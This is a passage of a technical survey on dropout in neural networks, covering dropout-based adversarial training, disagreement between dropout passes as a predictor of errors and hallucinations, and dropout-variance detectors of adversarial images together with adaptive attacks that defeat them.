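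R-AT finds the perturbation under one mask and uses it under two others, which is the opposite of what the argument for FreeLB recommends. It still raised BERT-base's GLUE test score from 78.3 to 79.6. Ni and colleagues report 88.6 for a single RoBERTa-large model and 88.4 for the FreeLB combination. Zhu and colleagues' own figure for FreeLB is higher, at 88.8, mainly because the two papers list different scores for one task. A perturbation that works only under one mask may be a poor guide to what harms the full model, so changing masks could have an advantage. Neither paper settles this, because neither compares the two approaches under attack.

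Ni and colleagues also trained three smaller networks from scratch. The table gives their average accuracy over four sets of texts.

| Network | Dropout only | R-Drop | Adversarial training | R-AT without the consistency loss | R-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 70.68% | 71.20% | 71.31% | 71.60% | 72.95% |
| Convolutional | 72.15% | 72.39% | 72.44% | 72.82% | 73.14% |
| Recurrent with attention | 73.40% | 73.35% | 73.68% | 73.96% | 74.52% |

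The consistency loss accounts for between a third and three-fifths of R-AT's gain over dropout alone. Using three masks instead of two made almost no difference on film reviews. Ni and colleagues describe the trained models as more robust, but they report only accuracy on unaltered text. Their theoretical argument does give some reason to expect greater robustness. If the differences between masks are ignored, training on the perturbed input penalizes the size of the loss gradient with respect to the embeddings, which should make small changes to the input less harmful.

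### Dropout that fades during adversarial training

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, measured accuracy under attack. Training an image classifier on PGD perturbations works but is slow, because each perturbation takes many steps. Training on the one-step attack from Goodfellow and colleagues is much faster, but the network can learn to defeat that attack without becoming robust. When this happens, the gradient of its loss at the original image no longer points towards harmful changes.

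Vivek and Babu tracked this using the ratio of the loss on attacked images to the loss on clean ones. In one-step training on MNIST, the ratio rose at first and then fell below 1 after about 2,000 updates, so the attacks were making the images easier to classify. At the same time, the loss on adversarial images from a separate network began to rise. They concluded that the network was overfitting to its own one-step attacks.

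Vivek and Babu's solution is to put dropout after every nonlinear layer, start at a high rate and reduce it steadily to zero. On CIFAR-10, the rate falls from 0.5 to zero over the first half of training. The usual arrangement, with dropout only after the fully connected layers, did not significantly improve robustness. A fixed rate in all layers did help on MNIST, with the best results at 0.4, but the right rate depends on the network, so they preferred a schedule.

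The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker who knows the network's weights can change each colour value by up to 8 of its 256 levels.

| Training | No attack | One-step attack | PGD, seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 28.2% | 0.03% |
| One-step adversarial | 94.0% | 98.5% | 0.09% |
| One-step adversarial with fading dropout | 82.0% | 52.0% | 45.7% |
| PGD adversarial | 85.7% | 54.0% | 47.2% |

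Without fading dropout, the network was more accurate on images from the one-step attack than on clean ones, but PGD reduced its accuracy almost to zero. With fading dropout, it was nearly as robust as a network trained on PGD perturbations, and each training epoch took 187 seconds instead of 820. However, its accuracy on clean images fell by 12 points, whereas the other methods in this section generally raised it.

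The result also held when Vivek and Babu used two other multi-step attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (which both look for the smallest change that causes an error), and adversarial images made with other networks. Running PGD for many more steps reduced accuracy only slightly. On MNIST, with a larger limit, accuracy under PGD was 88.5% with fading dropout, compared with 0.2% without it and 92.1% for PGD training. Vivek and Babu did not use AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that later became a standard test, so the true figures could be somewhat lower.

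When Vivek and Babu trained a network with the same dropout layers on clean images, it did not become significantly more robust. The robustness comes from the adversarial images, and dropout keeps the network from learning a way around them. The method does not train dropout passes to agree, and it uses no dropout masks in the second half of training on CIFAR-10. The finished network may therefore be robust to attack even if its passes still disagree when dropout is turned back on, but Vivek and Babu did not test this.

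The more recent *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) trains networks with chosen masks and no adversarial images. The masks hide the parts of an input that align most closely with the loss gradient, which are the parts a gradient-based attack would exploit. The paper reports accuracy on clean images and under three 20-step attacks: PGD and two versions of a variant that adjusts its own step size. These experiments address whether training on harmful masks can by itself make a network harder to attack, which the work on adversarial dropout left open. But the masks cover parts of the input, so even a clear success would not show that masks on hidden units have the same effect.

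## Whether disagreement predicts errors on ordinary and shifted inputs

An engineer with thousands of new, unlabelled photographs can't measure a classifier's error rate on them directly, but can run dropout passes and count the flips. If flips were about as common as errors, the count would give the error rate without any labelling. Flips might also show which photographs the classifier has mislabelled. A signal could work for one of these uses and fail for the other.

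### When disagreement equals the error rate

The theory behind the first use comes from research on separately trained networks. Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds. For each pair, they compared the first network's error rate with the share of test images that the two networks labeled differently. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images could disagree on none, if they make identical mistakes, or on as many as 20%, if they never err on the same image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. This was roughly true even of networks trained on only 2,000 images, which were wrong about half the time.

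To see why, consider all the networks that training could produce. For a given input, let $v_k$ be the share of them that choose class *k*, and $r_k$ the probability that *k* is correct. Two random networks disagree with probability

$$1-\sum_k v_k^2,$$

and one random network is wrong with probability

$$1-\sum_k v_k r_k.$$

Disagreement equals the error rate if the vote shares match the true probabilities. Jiang and colleagues assume slightly less. Among all input-class pairs with a vote share of 0.8, the class must be correct 80% of the time, and likewise for every other share. Disagreement then equals the error rate on average over the inputs.

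Suppose that 80% of the networks label each photograph in some group "dog" and 20% label it "wolf", and that 80% of the photographs do show dogs. Two networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The probability that a network mislabels a photograph is also 0.32, because it labels a wolf "dog" with probability 0.8 × 0.2 and a dog "wolf" with probability 0.2 × 0.8. If the networks were more alike, with 98% labeling each of the same photographs "dog", disagreement would fall to 0.04 but the error rate would fall only to 0.21, so using disagreement to estimate the error rate would give less than a fifth of the true value.

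The proof doesn't require the test images to resemble the training images, so Jiang and colleagues also tried shifted inputs. They used a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches showing seven kinds of object, and they trained networks on one style and tested them on all four. For networks pretrained on a large set of photographs, disagreement came close to the error rate except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

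### The need for calibration

Kirsch and Gal objected that the method is circular. Disagreement equals the error rate on new data only if the vote shares are calibrated on those data, and checking this requires the labels the method was meant to do without. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper. Calibration on older, labelled data may not carry over, because Kirsch and Gal found that ensembles are less well calibrated on inputs where their members disagree more, even when the inputs come from the same source as the training data. The estimate is therefore least reliable where disagreement is high, which is where an engineer would most want to use it.

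They also showed that the theorem holds for any predicted probabilities, including the softmax output of a single network, so the proof doesn't rely on anything specific to disagreement. Disagreement predicts error for separately trained networks because their vote shares are fairly well calibrated in practice, which the theorem does not guarantee.

There is less reason to expect disagreement between dropout passes to match the error rate. Sub-models share weights and so tend to make the same mistakes, which pushes the vote shares towards 0.98 when they should be 0.8. The vote shares also depend on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses. When masks add noise of size *s* to a margin *m*, the flip rate is about Φ(−*m*/*s*), and *s* grows in proportion to $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where *p* is the dropout rate. An input with a flip rate of 2% at a dropout rate of 0.1 would have one of about 15%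 at 0.3. The full model uses no dropout, so its error rate is the same in both cases. At most one dropout rate can make disagreement match the error rate, and an engineer needs labels to find it.

### Estimating accuracy while a model adapts

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) nonetheless uses dropout passes for test-time adaptation, where training several networks is impractical. In this setting, a deployed classifier keeps adjusting its weights to the unlabelled inputs it receives, for example to cope with fog. Adaptation sometimes makes the classifier much worse, and without labels nobody notices. AETTA runs ten dropout passes over each batch of 64 images and uses the average flip rate as a first estimate of the error rate.

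The proof assumes that the full model and its dropout passes are independent draws from the same collection of networks. They can't be strictly independent, because every sub-model is part of the full model. The equality can hold without independence, but AETTA does need the vote shares to be calibrated. In the example where the vote is split 0.8 to 0.2, a full model that follows the majority predicts "dog" every time. It is wrong about 20% of the photographs, and 20% of the passes differ from it.

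A failed adaptation destroys the calibration. The classifier typically starts to give a few labels to nearly everything, with great confidence, so flips become rare just as errors become common. Lee and colleagues therefore multiply the flip rate by a correction:

$$\text{estimated error rate} = \left(\frac{H(\bar q)}{\ln C}\right)^{-3} F,$$

where *F* is the average flip rate, *C* is the number of classes and $H(\bar q)$ is the entropy of the average prediction over all passes and all images in the batch. If the predictions cover all classes evenly, the fraction is 1 and nothing changes. Suppose instead that a classifier with ten classes has collapsed onto two of them, in equal shares, and that only 2% of labels flip. The fraction is 0.30, the correction multiplies the flip rate by about 37, and the estimate becomes 73%. If all ten classes are equally common, the true error rate is at least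 80%.

The correction treats any uneven batch as a sign of failure, so 64 photographs from a dog show would also trigger it. It also gives odd results when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, 64 confident predictions of 64 different classes give a factor of about 4.6, although nothing has gone wrong.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on images with 15 kinds of severe corruption, using a small residual network and six ways of adapting the network. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is for adapting to one corruption at a time, and the second is for adapting to all 15 one after another.

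| Basis of the estimate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AETTA | 5.05 / 6.00 | 8.63 / 5.74 | 9.55 / 9.24 |
| Average softmax confidence | 6.37 / 15.27 | 25.40 / 40.71 | 21.73 / 19.71 |
| Accuracy on labelled images from the original source | 17.66 / 14.04 | 29.96 / 22.32 | 28.69 / 26.15 |
| Agreement with the original model under adversarial perturbation | 21.83 / 20.45 | 19.91 / 17.16 | 15.45 / 15.18 |
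| Disagreement between the model before and after its latest update | 18.52 / 23.87 | 44.94 / 54.41 | 65.35 / 66.93 |

AETTA has the smallest gap in every column. Softmax confidence comes close only on CIFAR-10 with one corruption at a time. Lee and colleagues rescaled the softmax scores by the factor that worked best on CIFAR-10, so that baseline may be weaker than necessary on the other two datasets. They also picked AETTA's settings by hand, including a dropout rate of 0.4 for 10 classes, 0.3 for 100 and 0.2 for 1,000. They tested different numbers of passes, which hardly mattered, and different exponents for the correction, but they didn't test different dropout rates, the setting most likely to matter. Without the correction, the estimates were often inaccurate, so much of AETTA's success comes from detecting that the labels have become lopsided, which doesn't require dropout.

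Some gaps were also much larger than the averages. With a bigger network on ImageNet, the gap grew to 28 points for one adaptation method and 37 for another. On CIFAR-100, it was 20 points for a third method, while the estimate based on adversarial perturbation was off by only 8.

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues compared AETTA with Jiang and colleagues' method, which uses disagreement between separately trained networks, while a model adapted to each CIFAR-100 corruption in turn. The average gap was 5.74 points for AETTA and 8.17 for the separate networks. This wasn't a fair test of the two kinds of disagreement, because only AETTA had the correction for collapse. More than half of the difference comes from one adaptation method that collapses on these data, for which the gaps were 5.9 points for AETTA and 14.5 for the separate networks.

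The estimate was useful for detecting collapse. Lee and colleagues reset a model to its original weights whenever its estimated accuracy kept falling or dropped below 20%. This raised accuracy by an average of 11.7 points across the six adaptation methods, compared with 8.7 points for resetting exactly when the corruption changed. The gain was very uneven, however. Two methods that had been failing gained 37 and 49 points, and a third gained 1.6, but the other three each lost between 5 and 6 points because of unnecessary resets.

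### Nineteen transformers

AETTA's evidence is all from image classifiers. The widest survey of dropout at prediction time in language models is a March 2026 study by Caiado and Hahsler, who fine-tuned 19 transformers on 800 true-or-false items and tested them on another 200. In half of the items, which they call memory items, the task is to decide whether an answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage is correct. In the other half, which they call reasoning items, it is to decide whether a sentence is a sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They ran each model on the test items 100 times under each of five settings: dropout off, a rate of 0.1 throughout, 0.6 in the attention layers only, 0.6 in the feed-forward layers only, and 0.6 in both.

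Ten of the 19 models were less accurate at the ordinary rate of 0.1 than with dropout off. These five lost the most:

| Model | Accuracy, dropout off | Accuracy, rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| roberta-base-squad2 | 0.735 | 0.497 |
| albert-base-v2 | 0.640 | 0.489 |
| deberta-v3-base | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| electra-base-discriminator | 0.735 | 0.673 |
| spanbert-base-cased | 0.745 | 0.701 |

The fifth largest loss is only 4.4 points, so Caiado and Hahsler overstate the case when they describe the loss as severe in all ten. But the first row is a serious warning for anyone who wants to predict errors from dropout passes. With dropout on, roberta-base-squad2 did no better than chance, so its passes hardly reflect how the working model behaves.

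The table also allows a rough check of the link between disagreement and error. The first and fourth models both had an error rate of 26.5% with dropout off. With dropout on, one loses 23.8 points of accuracy and the other 6.2, so they must change at least 23.8% and 6.2% of their labels in an average pass. The true flip rates could be closer together, because flips that correct errors offset flips that introduce them. Still, the two models respond very differently to the same dropout rate, and this difference doesn't show in their error rates with dropout off.

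Stability did not predict accuracy either. The most accurate model, deberta-v3-small, had a standard deviation of 1.6 points between passes, compared with zero for GPT-Neo-125M and 3.4 points for roberta-base. However, this measure can miss most of the predictions that flip between passes.

One of Caiado and Hahsler's main conclusions, that reasoning withstands dropout better because it relies on more redundant circuits, does not follow from their data. When the dropout rate rose from 0.1 to 0.6 in all layers, average accuracy fell from 79.2% to 53.3% on memory items and went from 49.2% to 49.7% on reasoning items. But the models averaged only 50.8% on reasoning items with dropout off, and guessing gives 50%, so they had almost no accuracy above chance to lose.

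The other results also need some caution. With 200 test items, the standard error of an accuracy near 74% is about 3 points. The largest models have about 355 million weights, far fewer than current language models, and results could differ on tasks with more than two possible answers. The model that varied even with dropout off, albert-base-v2, had a spread of 1.3 points, so something random was still active in at least one of the supposedly deterministic runs. The researchers scored each pass as a whole, so the study can't show whether the flips fell on the items that a model got wrong.

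### Ranking single predictions

The softmax probability that the full model gives its chosen label can also help pick out individual mistakes, since a low probability is a natural warning sign. Computing it takes only one pass, so ten dropout passes are worth running only if their disagreement identifies mistakes better.

There is reason to expect the flip rate and softmax probability to predict errors about equally well. For two classes, ranking inputs by softmax probability is the same as ranking them by margin, and the flip rate adds information to the margin only if dropout masks disturb some inputs more than others. For this information to help find errors, the masks would have to disturb the misclassified inputs most.

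The AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random scores give 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. *SDE-Net* (2020) includes a comparison on two datasets of digits.

| Test images | Softmax, one pass | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.3% | 95.8% | 97.5% |
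| SVHN | 90.1% | 90.4% | 91.0% |

On SVHN, dropout ranks three more pairs per thousand correctly than softmax does, a gain of 0.3 points. This may be chance, since the standard deviation between training runs was 0.6 points for dropout. The gain on MNIST is larger, at 1.5 points, but results varied by about a point between runs, and an accurate MNIST classifier makes very few errors to rank.

Elaborate methods have not done better in larger comparisons either. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022) observed that researchers in separate fields had been testing different kinds of confidence score, each field with its own protocol. They tested the scores under one protocol on ordinary and shifted images, and the plain softmax score performed best overall.

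*Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (2022) compared softmax and dropout estimates of uncertainty on five datasets with two types of network. It advises against discarding softmax where computing power is limited, since its estimates can still be reasonable. However, the comparison uses calibration error, which measures whether predictions made with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. A score can be well calibrated on average and still be poor at distinguishing wrong predictions from correct ones.

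### Averaging or disagreement

When dropout passes help predict errors, disagreement between them may not be the reason. Many studies average the passes and compute an ordinary confidence score from the mean, which only partly reflects disagreement.

*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) tested how well the entropy of the mean of 30 dropout passes detects images from classes the network had never learned, for which any label it gives is wrong. This entropy worked better than the highest softmax probability, especially when the unknown classes were easy to tell from the known ones. But the entropy of a single ordinary pass did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from using the whole distribution instead of its largest value, and only a little came from dropout. A few networks were exceptions, and the extra passes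 made some of them much better at detection and others worse.

### Deep ensembles

Deep ensembles had the highest AUROC in both rows of the digit comparison, and a recent study also found them better than dropout, but only slightly. Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, compared five dropout passes with five separately trained networks, among other methods. They measured the correlation between uncertainty and error on four tasks where a network labels every pixel of an image. For dropout, it was 0.80 on roads in aerial photographs, 0.81 on blood vessels in the eye, 0.52 on liver scans and 0.37 on microscope images of brain tissue. The ensemble's correlations were higher on all four tasks, but never by more than 0.013. The correlations for the study's own method varied by about that much or more between training runs.

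The correlation between disagreement and error varies much more between tasks than between methods. A correlation of 0.80 accounts for 64% of the variance in the errors, while one of 0.37 accounts for only 14%. An engineer who tested dropout disagreement on roads and then relied on it for brain tissue would greatly overestimate how well it predicts errors, and using an ensemble instead would not prevent this.

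The methods differ more on shifted inputs. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues trained classifiers on one set of images and measured how well uncertainty separated those images from a very different set.

| Trained on | Other images | AUROC, dropout | AUROC, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 84.2% | 91.9% |
| MiniImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 81.6% | 84.1% |
| Blood cells | Tissue samples | 93.8% | 99.1% |
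| Tissue samples | Blood cells | 89.4% | 86.0% |

The ensemble did better than dropout in three of the four comparisons. It also classified more accurately, with 70.5% on MiniImageNet against 64.7% for dropout, but it takes five times as much training. The comparison doesn't include a plain softmax score, so it doesn't show how much either method improves on a single pass.

The results of Sarhangzadeh and colleagues' own method suggest that the masks are part of the problem. The method randomly swaps the function that each unit applies to its input instead of switching units off. It also takes one network and five passes, and it beat dropout in all four rows of the table, with 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 94.9% on tissue samples. They argue that dropout destroys information that later layers need, so some of the disagreement reflects that damage rather than the difficulty of the image. The collapse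 of roberta-base-squad2 at a dropout rate of only 0.1 is consistent with this explanation.

### Detecting hallucinations

A language model hallucinates when it states something false or unsupported by its source. Researchers have used dropout to detect hallucinations, though not always in the model that wrote the text. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) fine-tuned a separate transformer, DeBERTa-v3, to estimate the probability that an answer is a hallucination, given the question and some background text. They kept dropout on in this detector and averaged its estimates over 20 passes, while the model that wrote the answers ran as usual.

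The detector was tested on 4,500 answers, about half of them hallucinations that ChatGPT had written on request. Averaging 20 passes instead of using one raised accuracy from 91.3% to 93.2%, or roughly 85 more correct verdicts, but raised the AUROC only from 0.977 to 0.978. The extra passes hardly changed how the detector ranked the answers, so most of the gain must come from where the averaged probabilities fall relative to the cutoff between "faithful" and "hallucinated". A better cutoff for the single pass might have achieved much the same accuracy, but Chundru and Biswas don't report trying one.

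Chundru and Biswas also trained a small classifier to combine four signals: the single-pass probability, the average over the passes, the standard deviation between them, and the similarity in wording between the background text and the answer. Its accuracy was 93.1%, slightly below the 93.2% from averaging the 20 passes alone, and its AUROC fell to 0.960. They attribute the drop to the similarity score, which alone was worse than chance. Adding the standard deviation, a direct measure of disagreement, brought no visible benefit. They write that it is high on ambiguous inputs, but they give no figures for how well it identifies the detector's mistakes.

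A shift in subject harmed the detector much more than dropout could repair. On scientific claims from biomedicine, without further training, the detector had an AUROC of 0.515 and judged nearly every claim to be a hallucination. AETTA's correction is designed to detect this kind of collapse. The dropout passes of such a detector could agree almost perfectly.

### Errors made on purpose with dropout

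Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, use dropout to cause errors rather than to predict them. They train a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and predicts whether the model's answer is correct. Their probe is a single linear layer. Training it requires examples of wrong answers, but strong models make few mistakes on the questions available to researchers. Hager and colleagues therefore switched on dropout in the attention layers to make the model fail at easy questions, and trained the probe on those failures. They then applied the probe to the original model, without dropout, on hard questions.

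This tests an assumption behind treating disagreement as a warning, namely that a model disturbed by dropout is in a similar state to one that doesn't know the answer. It doesn't measure disagreement itself, because the model runs only once per question.

The results are mixed. Hager and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 14 billion weights on two sets of hard science questions, using probes that read the model's state either before or after the answer. Training the probes with dropout improved the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, in 11 of 12 settings. The score improved most for Llama 3.1 8B on graduate-level questions, falling from 0.719 to 0.267. The probe trained without dropout had been almost certain that every answer was right, although the model was right only 24.7% of the time.

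However, always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the probes trained with dropout did worse than that in eight of the 12 settings. They had mainly learned to be less confident and were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC rose in six settings and fell in six. It rose only where the ordinary probe was close to chance, at 0.56 or less, and fell in every setting where the ordinary probe had been of some use. For Llama on the second set of questions, for example, the AUROC of the probe that read the state after the answer fell from 0.741 to 0.708.

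On easy questions, the Brier score got worse in five of six settings. Dropout seems to produce something like a general lack of knowledge, which helps correct overconfidence, but it doesn't reproduce the specific signs that a given answer is wrong.

### Sampling several answers instead

Most language models can give different answers to the same question without dropout, because they draw each token at random from a probability distribution. The weights and the active units stay the same. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, distinguish this resampling of outputs from methods such as dropout, which vary the model's parameters.

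Disagreement between sampled answers and disagreement between dropout passes can give opposite readings. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B under every dropout mask. Ten sampled answers would include about four Bs, but ten dropout passes would all rank A first. Now suppose the full model gives A a probability of 0.99, but three masks in ten rank B first. Ten sampled answers would very likely all be A, and only the dropout passes would reveal the instability. For a one-letter answer, sampling estimates a probability that a single pass gives exactly. Sampling is more informative for longer answers, where an early choice of words can lead to a different conclusion.

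Longer answers also have to be compared by meaning, because "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, a common way to do this, groups sampled answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers mean one thing and three mean another, the entropy is 0.61 nats. According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), this method adds five to ten times the computation of a normal answer, about as much as five to ten dropout passes.

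Agreement between sampled answers has the stronger record on current language models. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 21 methods on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 models, with tasks in general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. The best two methods overall both measure how far sampled answers agree, although the ranking depended on the task. Such methods need only the model's output. Ou and colleagues classify Monte Carlo dropout as requiring access to the weights, full training and a large amount of computation. Many language models were also pretrained without dropout.

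Sampling, like dropout, can miss errors that a model makes consistently. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question were all wrong in the same way, while its internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. Dropout disturbs that internal state directly, so it might catch some errors that sampling misses. Testing this would require running both methods on the same model and questions, with equal numbers of passes and samples, and counting the consistent errors each one flags.

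## Detecting adversarial inputs by dropout disagreement

Suppose somebody alters the dog photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, and the classifier now labels it "wolf". An engineer would like to reject the altered photograph before anyone acts on its label. If the ten dropout passes disagree more on altered photographs than on ordinary ones, the engineer could reject any photograph on which disagreement exceeds a set threshold.

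There are two reasons to expect dropout passes to disagree more on an attacked photograph. First, natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and training constrains the network only there. An attack may push the photograph out of that region, where training has not made the sub-models agree. This explanation requires disagreement to rise away from the training data, which did not happen in Djupskås and colleagues' small networks. Second, an attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the photograph just across the decision boundary, where a dropout mask can easily flip the label back. This reason no longer holds if the attack continues further past the boundary.

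The earliest results were encouraging. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) reports that the entropy of the average of ten dropout passes could separate adversarial images from test images. In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) found that Bayesian networks were uncertain about both adversarial images and images with random noise. This similarity is a drawback for a detector because noisy photographs are common and mostly harmless.

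### The first dropout detector

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues built the best-known detector of this kind in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). They ran each image through a network 50 times, with a dropout rate of 0.5 in the layers near the output, and used the variance between passes to detect adversarial images. They attacked only test images that the network had classified correctly. For each adversarial image, they also made a noisy one with a random change of the same size.

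The table gives the share of adversarial images with a higher variance than the original image or its noisy version.

| Attack | MNIST, vs original | MNIST, vs noisy | CIFAR-10, vs original | CIFAR-10, vs noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 92.2% | 79.5% | 74.7% | 68.2% |
| Many steps, stopping when the label changes | 99.2% | 99.5% | 83.4% | 83.3% |
| Many steps, continuing well past that point | 60.7% | 35.6% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
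| Changing a few pixels | 98.7% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% | 96.6% | 92.9% | 88.2% |

In the third row, continuing the attack past the boundary on CIFAR-10 raised the variance for only 4% of images, even though the attack just took more steps and made no attempt to avoid detection. The high figures in the second row therefore seem to depend on the images being close to the boundary, not on their distance from the training data.

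Feinman and colleagues also estimated how close each image lay to the training images of its predicted class, using the outputs of the last hidden layer. A detector that combined this density estimate with the dropout variance had an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on house numbers. These figures do not show what dropout achieves alone. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector reached 95.4% against the attack that continued past the boundary, where the density estimate fell for 98.8% of images and the variance hardly ever rose. The detector was trained on adversarial images made with the same attacks, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar ones.

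### An attacker who knows about the detector

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against adaptive attacks, including the dropout detector. Their version used 30 passes and flagged an image if the variance, summed over the classes, exceeded 0.02. On MNIST, it caught 96% of images from two weak attacks and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary images.

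Carlini and Wagner then used their own, stronger attack. When it took no account of the detector, the detector caught 75% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Their first adaptive attack also did badly, and the detector still caught 60%. They traced the failure to how they had set up the search, changed it, and succeeded 98% of the time.

The defence did force the attack to change images more. Carlini and Wagner measured distortion as the Euclidean length of the change to the image. On MNIST, the average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the level people can notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained invisible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distortion of 1.1 spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 0.02, or five of the 256 brightness levels.

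Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken", and thought randomisation the most promising direction for future work. (They also call 3.68 the largest distortion that any defence required, but their own figure for the density estimate on MNIST is 3.81. On CIFAR-10 the density estimate was useless against their attack.)

Keeping the network's weights secret would not have helped much. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on different parts of the data and designed the adversarial images using the first. These images fooled the second network 90% of the time, and 98% of the time with 15% more distortion.

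### Wrong under nearly every mask

The detector can miss an adversarial input that the network misclassifies under nearly every mask. When masks add noise of size *s* to a margin *m*, the flip rate is about Φ(−*m*/*s*), whether or not the leading label is correct. Suppose *s* is 0.8 and "wolf" leads by 0.2 on the altered photograph. About 40% of passes flip the label, and the detector flags the photograph. If "wolf" leads by 2.4, only about 0.1% of passes flip the label. A genuine photograph of a dog with a margin of 1.6 has a flip rate of 2.3%, so the altered photograph looks safer than the genuine one.

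Since the sub-models share weights, a change that misleads one tends to push the others the same way. The attacker still has to move the image past the decision boundaries of almost all of them, which explains the extra distortion. Carlini and Wagner found that doing so was about as hard as fooling a separately trained network.

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, observed that during a single attack the variance between passes grew while the image's label was flipping, then shrank as the wrong label became more probable. This matches the contrast between the two many-step attacks in Feinman and colleagues' results.

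Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to improve the detector by replacing the single dropout rate with a separate probability for each unit, chosen for each image to minimize disagreement. More clean images should then fall below the threshold, which would reduce false alarms. They expected disagreement on adversarial images to shrink less, and they supported this with experiments, not a proof. The change can help with images on which the sub-models already disagree, but it gives no reason to expect better detection of images on which they agree.

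### Ambiguous digits and confident nonsense

Smith and Gal asked which measure of uncertainty a detector should use. A handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous but harmless, so a detector should let it through. Smith and Gal made such digits with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Averaging the compressed versions of two digits gives a plausible shape between them, while averaging their pixels gives two faint, overlapping digits unlike anything in the training data.

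For digits between classes, the entropy of the mean prediction was high for both plausible and overlapping shapes. Mutual information was low for the plausible shapes but rose for the overlapping ones. A comparison of 3,000 random pairs showed the same contrast. A detector based on entropy would therefore flag ambiguous handwriting, while one based on disagreement would mostly flag unfamiliar images.

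However, an attack that makes a wrong class very probable also lowers the entropy of the mean prediction, which is the upper limit on mutual information. An attacker can therefore suppress disagreement without trying to. If the passes give one of two classes an average probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.056 nats, so the mutual information cannot exceed that. The five passes with probabilities from 0.9 to 0.3 had mutual information of about 0.12 nats.

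Smith and Gal also found what they call "holes" in the uncertainty. They compressed each MNIST digit to two numbers so they could map the possible images, then measured the uncertainty at every point on the map. The dropout network's uncertainty was sensible near the data, but in some regions far from any training digit the network was very confident about essentially meaningless images, including a shapeless blob that it labelled 2. Pooling the passes of several separately trained dropout networks removed some of these holes. Smith and Gal suggest that attacks can exploit the holes, which would undermine the first reason for expecting adversarial inputs to cause disagreement.

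### Cats and dogs

Smith and Gal then fine-tuned a large image network to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs, with dropout only before the last layer, and ran 20 passes per image. The detector had to separate adversarial images from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. The first two numeric columns show the detector's AUROC with dropout on, and the last two show the share of attacks that changed the label. All results are for the smaller of two attack sizes.

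| Attack | Entropy of the mean | Mutual information | Attack success, dropout off | Attack success, dropout on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 42.6% | 55.7% | 51.7% | 56.3% |
| Many steps | 7.1% | 72.8% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Many steps with momentum | 4.8% | 65.7% | 74.3% | 91.7% |

Mutual information detected adversarial images better than chance, but not reliably. Entropy did far worse than chance against the stronger attacks because the network was more confident about adversarial images than about natural ones. On these photographs, the attacks succeeded more often with dropout on, at both sizes, although Smith and Gal write that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones.

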